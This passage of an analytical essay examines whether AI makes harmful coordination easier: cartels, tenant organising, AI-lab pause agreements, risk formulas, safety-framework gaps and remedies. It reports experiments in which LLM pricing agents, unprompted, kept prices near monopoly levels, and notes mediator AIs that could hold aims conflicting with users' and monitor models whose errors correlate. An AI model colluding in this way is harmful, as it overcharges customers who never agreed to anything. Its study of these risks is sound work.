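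Each version ran 21 times, with 300 rounds per run. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both prompts, though neither mentioned collusion. They were much higher with the prompt about profitability, sometimes above the monopoly price, and the firms' combined profits came close to a monopolist's.

One reason may be a wish to avoid price wars, which some agents expressed in their notes. Fish and colleagues tested whether this affected prices by resetting the simulations to earlier rounds and replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by about 5% of the monopoly mark-up. A sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered it by about the same amount.

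Agents also tended to cut their prices after a competitor did, as they would if they were punishing the competitor. But a $1 cut by the competitor led to a cut of only about ten cents in the next round with the profitability prompt, and about two cents with the other prompt.

When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 to prefer earlier profits to later ones, the average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685. This doesn't quite match the cartel model or laboratory experiments with people, in both of which impatience makes collusion harder. Fish and colleagues suggest that mentioning the future may have led GPT-4 to take it into account more.

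More capable models don't necessarily compete harder. In February 2026, agents built on GPT-5.2 charged an average of 1.79 with the profitability prompt. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) found a weaker effect with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the same prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the prompt about undercutting, the average price was below the competitive price. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that agents in a market with several goods colluded in a different way, by dividing the goods between them instead of competing for all of them.

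The main experiments had only two sellers, the easiest number for a cartel, so they provide little evidence about a market with thousands of plumbers. Agents can also still gain by undercutting the others. When Fish and colleagues had agents with the two different prompts compete, the agent with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more, which gives its competitor a reason to switch prompts.

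Still, these results weaken two of Buterin's barriers in small markets. Nobody has to propose anything illegal, so nobody has to overcome a moral objection, and there are no negotiations to break down. A merchant who wants to compete honestly might even ask a chatbot whether it would collude and be told firmly that it would not, as Fish and colleagues found with ChatGPT. But the agents replaced an agreement between people instead of helping people make one. The results are therefore better evidence that harm can occur without malign intent than that the limit on what people can do together has risen.

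Garra also tested three ways of lowering prices. A warning in the prompt reduced them, but not to the competitive level. Charging the firms for the damages they could expect to pay brought prices under the profitability prompt close to that level. Adding a third seller that set its prices at random worked best, pushing prices below the competitive benchmark for a three-seller market. If real markets work similarly, the plumbers' customers should put more effort into attracting a new competitor than into asking software companies to give their models stricter instructions.

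### Who gains more from easier organising

A cartel often harms far more people than it has members, and each victim has less at stake than each member. Suppose 5,000 plumbers overcharge a million households by $100 a year, so that each plumber gains $20,000. If taking part in an organisation takes $300 worth of a person's time, the plumbers will organise but the households won't.

Suppose that language models cut the cost of organising from $300 to $30. This makes almost no difference to the plumbers, who would have paid far more. If they weren't already colluding, something else must have been stopping them. But the households now have more to gain from organising than it costs them. A general fall in the cost of organising can therefore help the victims more than the offenders, which counts against Premise 5.

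But households can still free-ride on one another. They also have to find out that they are being overcharged, while the plumbers know their plan from the start. A tool that helped both sides equally once they began organizing would leave the plumbers with that head start.

The harm to outsiders depends on how long each side takes to organise, as well as on the cost. If the plumbers take two months to form a cartel, and their customers take 14 months from the same starting date to break it, the customers overpay for 12 months. If language models halve both times, the customers overpay for only six months. Speeding up both sides equally therefore reduces the damage from each cartel, but the total damage can still increase if easier organising more than doubles the number of cartels.

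A faster response is also much less useful when the damage is permanent. Customers can recover from a year of high prices, and sometimes get their money back, but people may not get another chance to respond after a coup. Premise 5 is therefore most convincing for harm that is secret, sudden or irreversible, and weakest for harm that builds slowly in public, such as the traffic from Elm Street. This judgement is based on theory, because no study has compared how much language models help a colluding group with how much they help its victims.

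### When too little coordination is the danger

Some of the worst risks people face come from a failure to work together. Pandemics spread further when countries hide outbreaks to protect their trade. Climate change continues partly because countries can free-ride on one another's emissions cuts.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took this argument further in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one may be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. An example would be a nuclear bomb that anyone could make in a kitchen. Bostrom also considered technologies that would reward whichever country attacked first, and others that would tempt millions of people to do a little damage each.

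Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. States can't reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everybody opposes, and the world can't reliably solve problems that need all states to act. People's motives also vary widely, so somebody will probably misuse any weapon that is easy to make. Bostrom didn't claim to know that the hypothesis is true, but he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

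If Bostrom is right, keeping coordination difficult isn't a safe choice. But his hypothesis doesn't favour every improvement in coordination. A weapon that takes a team of 50 to build is less dangerous while such teams are hard to assemble, so easier organising could help a group build and use the weapon as well as help everyone else prevent it. Bostrom's remedies, much stronger policing and global governance, would also be frightening in the hands of a tyrant.

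Many people who build AI think their own industry has a coordination problem. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In the text, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the signatories warn that progress could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control AI systems, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development, but didn't ask anyone to slow down immediately.

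OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, which is unusually good evidence that companies in a race can want a way out of it. The statement is weaker evidence of what most of their staff think, since only about 4% of employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed it at the time of one count. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes the companies' difficulty as a prisoner's dilemma. In September, state lawmakers went further in a letter (New York State Assembly, 2026) urging the companies to agree on a pacing framework at once.

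Such an agreement could closely resemble the plumbers' cartel. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that American law usually condemns agreements between competitors to restrict output, without considering their reasons. A joint pause would be such an agreement, because competing labs would agree not to develop or release products. The Supreme Court has also rejected a similar defence from an association of engineers, which argued that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. The Court refused to accept that competition itself could be the danger.

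Felstead describes a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a company would pause work on a model that failed a test for dangerous capabilities. Other companies would then pause work on similar models until researchers had dealt with the problem. A purely voluntary version would carry little legal risk, but no company could be sure that the others would pause too. Verification and penalties for cheating would give them that assurance, but would also help prove in court that they had an agreement. It would be easier to defend an arrangement in which an outside auditor had a separate contract with each company, though one company's failed test would still restrict another's output.

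Judging an agreement by its form would therefore put a pause in the same category as the cartel. They differ in how they affect outsiders. The cartel's customers pay more and get nothing in return, while a pause that prevented a catastrophe would protect people who had no part in the agreement. But it could also protect the leading companies from new competitors. So Felstead wants a narrow legal exception, with conditions that stop companies from using safety as an excuse for ordinary collusion. If Congress required companies to stop at specified thresholds, they would be obeying a law rather than conspiring, though he doesn't expect such a law soon.

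AI companies can already cooperate when the burden falls on someone else. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three rivals have shared information to detect Chinese competitors who extract results from their models in breach of their terms of service. Their reasons may be good, but it's easier for companies to agree to stop an outsider than to agree to restrain themselves.

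A language model could help the companies draft an agreement or compare their safety tests. But they mainly lack a lawful way to commit to a pause and a reliable way to check that everyone has stopped. The case for pacing shows that better coordination could be very valuable, but not that language models provide either of these.

### Cooperative skill can also serve coercion

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a 2020 paper by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, calls for researchers to build AI that helps people and machines cooperate, but it also describes possible harms. People who cooperate better can exclude others or collude against them. Research on cooperation may also improve the ability to deceive and threaten. These abilities are hard to separate from cooperation, which often depends on the threat of punishment.

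If a delegate learns that a tenant wants to stay near her daughter's school, it could propose a longer lease, which might suit both sides. A landlord with the same information could demand a much higher rent because he would know she won't leave. Similarly, the ability to make believable promises helps people make believable threats.

Dafoe and colleagues are still optimistic overall. They expect gains in coercive skill to partly cancel out, as two chess players who both improve may win as often as before, while gains in cooperative skill add up. This would count against Premise 5, but the cancelling depends on both sides improving. If only the landlord has a skilled delegate, nothing cancels his advantage. The argument is also weaker for collusion, because customers who get better at cooperating with one another don't automatically make the plumbers worse at it.

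In *Coercive Cooperation*, Eric Drexler, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, argues that one great power could pressure another to accept an arrangement that benefits both. He gives each side a payoff of 95 if both seek defensive security. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other loses 100. If both seek domination, each faces an uncertain result between those extremes. Drexler thinks advanced AI could make the cooperative outcome feasible by designing defensive weapons and systems for verifying them.

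By Drexler's numbers, a state gains only five points by seeking domination when the other side cooperates, so a small penalty should be enough to deter it. But fear is a bigger obstacle than greed. Suppose a contest between two states that both seek domination is worth zero on average, and seeking domination always carries a penalty of ten. If p is the chance that the other side will cooperate, cooperation is the better choice when

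95p − 100(1 − p) ≥ 90p − 10(1 − p),

which requires p to be at least about 95%. Even a state that would gladly cooperate needs to be almost certain of the other side. A tool that only helps them talk won't provide that certainty, and a threat delivered through it might well reduce it.

Drexler prefers that a state warn its rival about what the arms race is likely to do to both sides anyway, rather than threaten to punish it. The distinction is helpful, but a weaker state may have trouble telling a warning from a threat, and the stronger one may sincerely believe that an arrangement serves both when it doesn't.

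### Defence-favoured coordination

Forethought accepts most of these dangers but still thinks some coordination tools are worth building. It calls these tools "defence-favoured" because they should help people protect themselves more than they help anyone do harm. It doesn't want to speed up coordination technology in general, and it says it isn't yet confident which versions are best. Its position therefore supports examining each tool separately rather than treating them all as safe.

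One of the hardest choices is whether a tool should work in secret. If a registry shows everyone what its users want, a landlord can look up the tenants who are planning to organise, but if it shows nobody, criminals can use it to find one another. Forethought suggests filtering who can see what, but has no settled solution.

A secret ballot protects voters and also prevents them from proving to a buyer how they voted. Buterin recommends this kind of privacy because it makes collusion harder. The confidential checks described earlier keep an act private but still let someone prove it. A plumber could use one to prove privately that she had charged the cartel's price.

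A tool could keep its members' names private but publish what they agreed to do. Tenants planning a lawful campaign could usually accept that condition, but plumbers fixing a price couldn't. The plumbers could use another tool without the condition, but they would have to find one they all trusted. The condition would also seriously burden people organising against a repressive government, who may need to hide their plans as well as their names.

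The benefits also depend on who gets a tool first. For example, a system that analyses an organisation's rules could find a loophole that lets a minority take control. If all members had the system, they could close the loophole, but a minority that had it alone could use the loophole before anyone else noticed. Forethought expects businesses to be quick to adopt tools that speed up negotiation and networking, because they profit from them, while governments and very large groups may be slower. The tools could also be expensive to run, which would favour the wealthy. Forethought therefore wants developers to focus on groups that the market would serve late, and to build public trust in the tools early.

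It also argues that someone will almost certainly build these tools anyway, so careful developers can do more good by influencing their design than by staying out. The prediction is plausible for negotiation software, which has obvious customers. But a careful developer might also bring the technology forward by a year or publish methods that a careless one copies. The argument gives more reason to think that staying out achieves little than that building helps.

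The case is stronger for building tools that the market neglects, such as software that lets citizens check a government's public claims against its records. Few companies would profit from such software, so a charity's funding probably affects whether it gets built. Confidential monitoring also needs outside funding, according to Forethought, but it would be especially useful to a cartel. A lack of commercial interest therefore doesn't show that a tool favours defence.

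Some readers of Forethought's proposal worried more about the AI system mediating between people. If one system represented people, negotiated for them, settled their disputes and checked that they complied, someone who manipulated it could influence every stage. The system could also have aims that conflict with its users'. A co-author of the proposal replied that manipulation by people deserves more attention now, because many of the tools could run on models not much stronger than today's. Developers could also run older models alongside newer ones and investigate when the models disagree.

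That check works only if the models fail in different cases. If each of two models independently misses 10% of manipulated negotiations, both will miss only 1%, but if they miss the same ones, the second model won't catch anything the first missed. In the trading experiments described earlier, more capable models made more similar decisions, even when they came from different developers, so developers shouldn't assume that the errors are independent.

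Another reader asked what would stop people from feeding a monitoring system convincing fake evidence, which the system would certify as genuine. The author agreed that this was technically the hardest part and suggested giving the system cameras or robots so that it could investigate for itself. Those might show whether the roof still leaks, but they would help less in deciding whether the landlord had broken a vaguely worded promise.

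A third concern was that honest delegates could put their owners at a disadvantage. If a delegate always tells the truth and the other side can lie, people may prefer to negotiate for themselves or look for a delegate that lies. The author pointed out that an honest delegate can still withhold information, and that a reputation for honesty could win its owner better deals. A widely used delegate could build such a reputation over thousands of negotiations, which few individuals can do.

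People would also be safer if they could leave an intermediary they no longer trusted. A compromised mediator could mislead every tenants' association that uses it, not just one, as a dishonest organiser can. If members kept their own copies of their agreements and could move them to a different service, they could carry on without whoever had taken control, roughly as Steem's users did. They would first have to notice that something was wrong, and they would need a way to reach one another without the mediator.

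## How to assess a system that makes coordination easier

The same tool can help tenants bargain and help landlords compile a blacklist, so it's more useful to assess one joint action at a time than to ask whether the tool is safe in general. The procedure below combines parts of published risk assessments with questions from the economics of coordination, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Name the joint action. Say who would act together, how many of them it would take, what they would do and how soon.
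2. Find the binding constraint, the obstacle that is actually stopping them.
3. Estimate how far the system relaxes that constraint compared with the tools people already have.
4. Identify the people outside the group who would bear the cost.
5. Ask whether those people could notice and respond in time.
6. Ask whether anyone could reverse the result.

We need a specific case to assess, such as two hundred landlords who share a list of tenants who have joined a union, and refuse to let to anyone on it. "Landlords organising" is too vague, because it could also mean a bulk order of boilers. To find what is stopping the landlords, we can imagine removing one obstacle at a time, as in the friction test described earlier. If they already share a group chat and hold back only because they fear a lawsuit, better messaging won't change much.

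Naming the action and comparing the system with existing tools both come from published methods. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues applied one of these, marginal-risk analysis, to openly released AI models in 2024. The analyst starts with a specific threat and examines how much a model adds to what people could already do without it. The analyst also considers how well people can defend themselves, which covers much of step 5. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar test. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could lead to a "net new" outcome, meaning one that people couldn't achieve at that scale or cost with older tools, such as those of 2021. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, which is close to asking whether anyone could reverse it.

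Developers already look for binding constraints when they assess weapons risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for AI that can replace the scarce expertise that is "currently the primary barrier" to developing new chemical and biological weapons. Applying the same idea to landlords extends it beyond weapons, and asking which outsiders are harmed comes from economics rather than AI safety.

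The answer can depend on what the system is compared with. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) takes into account what other public models can do. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google's own release probably adds little risk. This comparison is reasonable for a single release, but if five companies each compare their model with the other four, each may conclude that its model adds nothing, although together they have made the blacklist easy. Parfit's torturers could have reasoned in the same way. A company deciding on a release should compare it with today's tools, while a government considering a rule for the whole industry should compare today's tools with a world without language models.

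### Putting numbers on one action

Let F be the chance that the action is feasible, A the chance that someone attempts it if it is, U the chance that nobody stops it, and S the harm it does if it succeeds. The expected harm is F × A × U × S. If the system changes only feasibility, the added risk is

(F₁ − F₀) × A × U × S,

where F₀ is the chance before the system arrives and F₁ the chance afterwards.

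The numbers in this landlord example are invented. Suppose the system raises the chance that a blacklist is feasible from 10% to 30%. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance the landlords would attempt a blacklist if it were feasible, a 50% chance that nobody would stop them, and that a successful blacklist would cost tenants $10 million. The system then adds an expected cost to tenants of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 × $10 million, or $200,000.

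Now suppose rejected tenants use the same system to compare their experiences, and notice that landlords keep turning union members away. If this reduces the chance that nobody stops the blacklist to 10%, the expected harm falls from $100,000 before the system to $60,000 with it. The added risk is minus $40,000, even though blacklists have become three times as feasible. In general, if A and S stay the same, the added risk is

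A × S × (F₁U₁ − F₀U₀).

This is negative when U falls by a larger factor than F rises. Here, the chance that nobody stops the blacklist would have to drop below about 17%. That threshold would be even lower if landlords became more willing to try once the plan looked workable.

If an action was impossible before, F₀ is zero, so the added risk can't be negative, even if people stop all of the new harm. The system could still reduce harm overall by helping people stop other schemes that were already feasible, so an assessor should add up the results for several actions. The formula leaves out benefits such as mended roofs, which need a separate estimate.

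The chances being multiplied have to refer to the same people. Suppose the system makes a blacklist feasible for 10% of 1,000 landlord groups, and 10% of the groups want one. Multiplying these shares suggests that ten groups both want a blacklist and can make one. But if the groups that want one are also the ones that learn to use the system, there could be 100. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that using one universal product of risk factors for AI catastrophes hides differences between the ways a catastrophe could happen. They also analyse recovery separately from prevention, because people may fail to stop a harm but still be able to repair it.

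The final figure is only a rough estimate. If each of the four factors could be three times too high or too low, their product could be 81 times too high or too low. The formula is more useful for comparing two versions of a system, because many of the errors are the same for both.

### A city service and a deal-broker

Suppose a city of a million people opens a free deliberation service to all residents. A language model combines their views into proposals, and the city publishes each proposal with its number of supporters in each district. One action to assess is a campaign by 3,000 residents of a well-off district to move a planned waste depot to a poorer one.

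These residents already dislike the depot, and the council would listen to a large, united group. The main obstacle is that they haven't agreed on an alternative site. Petition websites collect signatures but don't help people choose a site, so the service could help a lot. Any harm would fall on people near the new site. They could read the proposal on the day it appears, and they might have three months before the council votes. The council could change the plan much more easily than it could move a finished depot.

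A language model could act as a confidential deal-broker for competing firms. Each firm would tell the model its costs, spare capacity and plans, and the model would suggest deals without revealing anything else. Two bakeries might use it to arrange to share a delivery van. Six concrete suppliers might use it to divide a region between them, so that each has its own customers and can charge them more.

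Six suppliers can find one another without help, but they hold back from colluding because someone would have to make an illegal proposal and each would be tempted to poach the others' customers. The broker could reduce both obstacles by suggesting "efficient delivery zones" unprompted and then checking invoices for poaching. Builders would pay more without knowing why. A court might later award them damages, but that wouldn't bring back building firms that had already closed.

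The table gives invented numbers for both systems. The restricted broker won't discuss competitors' prices, customers or territories, and it keeps a record that a court can inspect.

| Situation | Feasible | Attempted | Not stopped | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City, no service | 20% | 50% | 60% | $2m | $120,000 |
| City, both districts use the service | 40% | 50% | 25% | $2m | $100,000 |
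| City, only the well-off district uses it | 40% | 50% | 60% | $2m | $240,000 |
| Suppliers, no broker | 5% | 30% | 50% | $20m | $150,000 |
| Suppliers, secret broker | 40% | 30% | 80% | $20m | $1,920,000 |
| Suppliers, restricted broker | 10% | 30% | 40% | $20m | $240,000 |

The city service reduces expected harm by $20,000 if people in both districts use it, but increases it by $120,000 if only people in the well-off district do. Before launching it, the city should find out who is likely to join, and perhaps pay for interpreters and a telephone line. The secret broker adds $1.77 million in expected harm. Restricting it cuts that to $90,000, and the value of shared vans and other lawful deals might well be greater than that.

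Both services could run on the same language model, so a test of the model alone wouldn't distinguish them. They differ in who can join and what the operator publishes.

### An experiment that could measure the ceiling

The change in feasibility needs evidence more than any other number in these calculations, and an experiment could measure it. Researchers could recruit people into groups of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128, and give the system to a randomly chosen half of the groups of each size. The other groups would get an ordinary group chat, polls and shared documents, because real groups already have these.

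Each group would have an hour to agree on a plan and carry it out. Each member would know something the others didn't, such as which jobs she could do and at what cost, and everyone would earn a bonus if enough members did their part. In some tasks, a member could earn more by breaking her promise. In others, the plan that earned the group the most would take money from a separate set of participants, who had accepted this possibility when they signed up.

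The researchers could define the ceiling as the largest group size at which at least half of the groups succeed. If that size is 32 without the system and 64 with it, the ceiling on this task has doubled. If the system only raised the success rate of eight-person groups from 80% to 95%, the ceiling would not change.

The same experiment could estimate the other parts of the formula. Paying some groups specifically to carry out a harmful plan would show whether the plan is feasible, and leaving other groups free to choose would show how often people attempt it. Researchers could also let the participants who stand to lose try to block the plan, and give only half of them the system to measure how much it improves their response.

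With 20 groups in each condition, the experiment would need 10,080 people, not counting those who might lose money. Paying each person $15 would cost about $151,000. If, at a single group size, 10 of 20 groups succeeded without the system and 15 of 20 with it, the difference could easily be due to chance, so researchers would need to look at the pattern across all sizes. An hour's work among strangers also can't reproduce the risk of eviction or the trust between neighbours who have known each other for years.

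Experiments described earlier have parts of this design, but not all of it. The Habermas Machine's groups had at most five people, and Microsoft's simulated market and Fu and colleagues' coalitions used AI agents instead of people. None of these experiments measured the size at which human groups start to fail, or let a group profit at the expense of other participants.

### What the safety frameworks cover

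Many developers already assess their models for severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published policies for doing so. These policies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches them.

OpenAI has two such documents, the Preparedness Framework and the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The second explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. The EU has a code of practice for general-purpose models, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the four risks that need particular attention under the code.

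| Framework | Main categories |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness | "Biological and Chemical", "Cybersecurity", "AI Self-improvement" |
| OpenAI, Governance | "Cyber offense", "Chemical, biological, radiological & nuclear", "Harmful manipulation", "Loss of control" |
| Anthropic | "Non-novel chemical/biological weapons production", "Novel chemical/biological weapons production", "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", "Automated R&D in key domains" |
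| Google | "CBRN", "Cyber", "Harmful Manipulation", "Machine Learning R&D and Misalignment" |
| EU code, from ALLAI | "CBRN", "loss of control", "cyber offense capabilities", "harmful manipulation" |

(CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

None of these categories covers making it easier for people to organise. Some could still cover an extreme case, such as a group that used AI to attack a power grid, but only as a cyber attack. The companies' frameworks would probably not cover the concrete suppliers or the waste depot.

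One reason is the scale of harm the companies have in mind. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A coup could cause harm on that scale, but a regional cartel couldn't. OpenAI also requires tests that closely track the potential for harm, and nobody has one for the coordination ceiling. The framework mentions collusion only as something an AI model might do with the models that oversee it. The categories may soon change. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework.

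Harm that builds up slowly is also easy to miss. One example OpenAI gives of a systemic risk is a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses "arising from a single incident". The plumbers who overcharge a million households by $100 a year would take $1 billion in ten years, but through millions of separate bills rather than one incident. OpenAI's description is only an example, so it could still count such harm.

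The closest category is harmful manipulation, in which OpenAI includes "coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion". According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), Google uses the term for powerful manipulative capabilities that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Both definitions fit a swarm of fake supporters. But an intermediary that truthfully tells 100 people that enough others are willing to act can change what all 100 do without manipulating anyone.

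OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This probably applies to coordination too, because the harm depends on how many people use a system and what they are trying to do. Google mentions structural risks when it explains why it tracks AI that speeds up machine-learning research, but it doesn't give them a separate category.

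Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closer to addressing coordination, since it covers progress that could rapidly disrupt "the global balance of power". Once AI reaches that threshold, Anthropic recommends internal controls that even a developer's chief executive can't get around. These controls could help prevent a small group from seizing power, but the threshold depends on what AI can do in research, not on how many people it can bring together. Anthropic leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

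Anthropic treats coordination among developers as a safety problem. It rewrote the policy in 2026 because a developer that paused alone might let less careful rivals set the pace of development. Some of its commitments now apply only when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. But it has no threshold for AI that helps users solve the same kind of problem, as when tenants will each join a strike only if enough neighbours do.

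The EU code leaves the most room to cover this risk. Besides the four listed categories, companies that sign it have to consider risks to public safety, fundamental rights and society, including harm to democratic processes. Language models overwhelming courts or councils across Europe could count, even if nobody meant harm. However, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) limits the safety chapter to companies that provide the most capable models, "and not AI systems". A small firm that built the deal-broker on another company's model would therefore fall outside it, and the model's provider might not know that the broker existed.

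Gaps in company policies can carry over into law. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that such policies have served as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and for laws in California and New York. Researchers have begun to fill part of the gap. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) sorts failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, but it covers AI agents rather than people who organise with AI's help. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want researchers to test government channels as systems with limited capacity. A council could, for example, simulate a rising number of appeals, which could all be honest, and find the point at which delays become unacceptable.

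### Remedies and what they cost lawful groups

People had ways to prevent collusion long before AI. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a taxonomy of such methods by Idowu and colleagues, including sanctions, leniency for those who confess, whistleblowing, auditing and changes to how a market works. They wanted to apply these methods to AI agents, and they pointed out that harmful collusion can be hard to tell from useful cooperation, a "boundary problem" that is just as serious for people.

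A transparency duty could legally require an intermediary to publish what a group has agreed to do, the condition suggested earlier for coordination tools. This would mainly make it more likely that someone stops a harmful plan, but it would also reveal tenants' plans to their landlord. Requiring publication only once a group has committed to act would reduce this problem. The duty could also be limited to agreements between competing sellers, but then it would not cover Elm Street's traffic plan.

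Limits on confidential brokering are narrower. A broker could refuse to accept competitors' prices or customer lists but still help them share vans. This would make a cartel less feasible and hardly affect tenants, who aren't competing sellers. But it would also hinder some useful agreements, including a joint pause by AI companies that need to compare confidential test results. Lawmakers could allow exceptions, but someone would have to decide which agreements deserve one.

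Access rules are less effective than they might seem. Checking identities would keep out fake supporters, but it would also keep out people without documents. If 2% of residents couldn't pass the check, a city of a million would exclude 20,000 people. A limit on group size would be worse. It would stop a rent strike by 5,000 households but not the six concrete suppliers, and a small group can do a lot of damage when each member controls a large share of a market.

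Whistleblower protection burdens lawful groups relatively little, since they have less to hide. If each of 20 firms in a cartel has a 2% chance of reporting it in any year, there is about a 67% chance that none of them will. Protection from retaliation and lighter penalties for the first firm to confess might raise each firm's chance to 10%, which would reduce the chance that none of them reports it to 12%. But if AI delegates arranged everything, there may be no human witness, so the law might also have to require that each firm receive a readable record of what its delegate agreed to. Whistleblowing also doesn't help with the waste depot, because nobody involved is breaking a rule.

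Deliberate delays give outsiders time to respond. Suppose a campaign used to take ten weeks to organise, and the people it would harm need six weeks to respond. If a language model cuts the organising time to two weeks, those people are four weeks short, and a four-week wait between agreement and action would make up the difference. A delay is most useful when the harm would be sudden or hard to reverse, but it's useless if the outsiders never learn of the plan. It can also hurt people with urgent needs, such as tenants who have no heating in January. Having a council wait before it acts on a proposal would do less damage than forbidding residents to organise quickly.

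Developers sometimes choose blunter rules. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying among the company's ways of handling persuasion risks. These restrictions can stop a company from mass-producing political messages. Depending on how OpenAI applies them, they could also affect tenants who want help persuading their council, while a professional lobbying firm can pay its staff to write.

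### When monitoring becomes surveillance

If a company monitored its users for signs of organising in order to find harmful groups, it would probably also flag lawful ones, because they show the same signs, such as shared demands, sudden bursts of messages and requests to keep plans quiet. Suppose a service hosts 100,000 groups, of which 50 are planning something harmful. A detector that catches 90% of the harmful groups and wrongly flags 2% of the lawful ones would flag 45 harmful groups and about 2,000 lawful ones. Large protest movements and unions would probably attract more attention than six firms that exchange a few messages.

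Even a company with good intentions would then have a list of organisers. A government could demand it, a thief could steal it, and a landlord could use it against tenants. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the US Supreme Court refused to let Alabama obtain a civil rights organisation's membership lists, because members whose names had become public had suffered reprisals and others might be afraid to join. Even a small deterrent could stop a whole group from acting. In Granovetter's model, if the one person willing to start alone stays at home because somebody might be watching, nobody else acts either.

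Much of the useful information can be gathered without watching groups. A competition authority can look for suspicious patterns in prices, and a council can count the letters it receives and measure how long people wait for an answer. These checks can detect harm without revealing who belongs to which association. They would miss a plot that hasn't yet had visible effects, and investigators may need private messages to stop one. A court could require them to show specific grounds for suspicion first, as it can when police want to search a house. Companies could also delete records of lawful groups quickly, so that a later government with different aims would have fewer records to demand.
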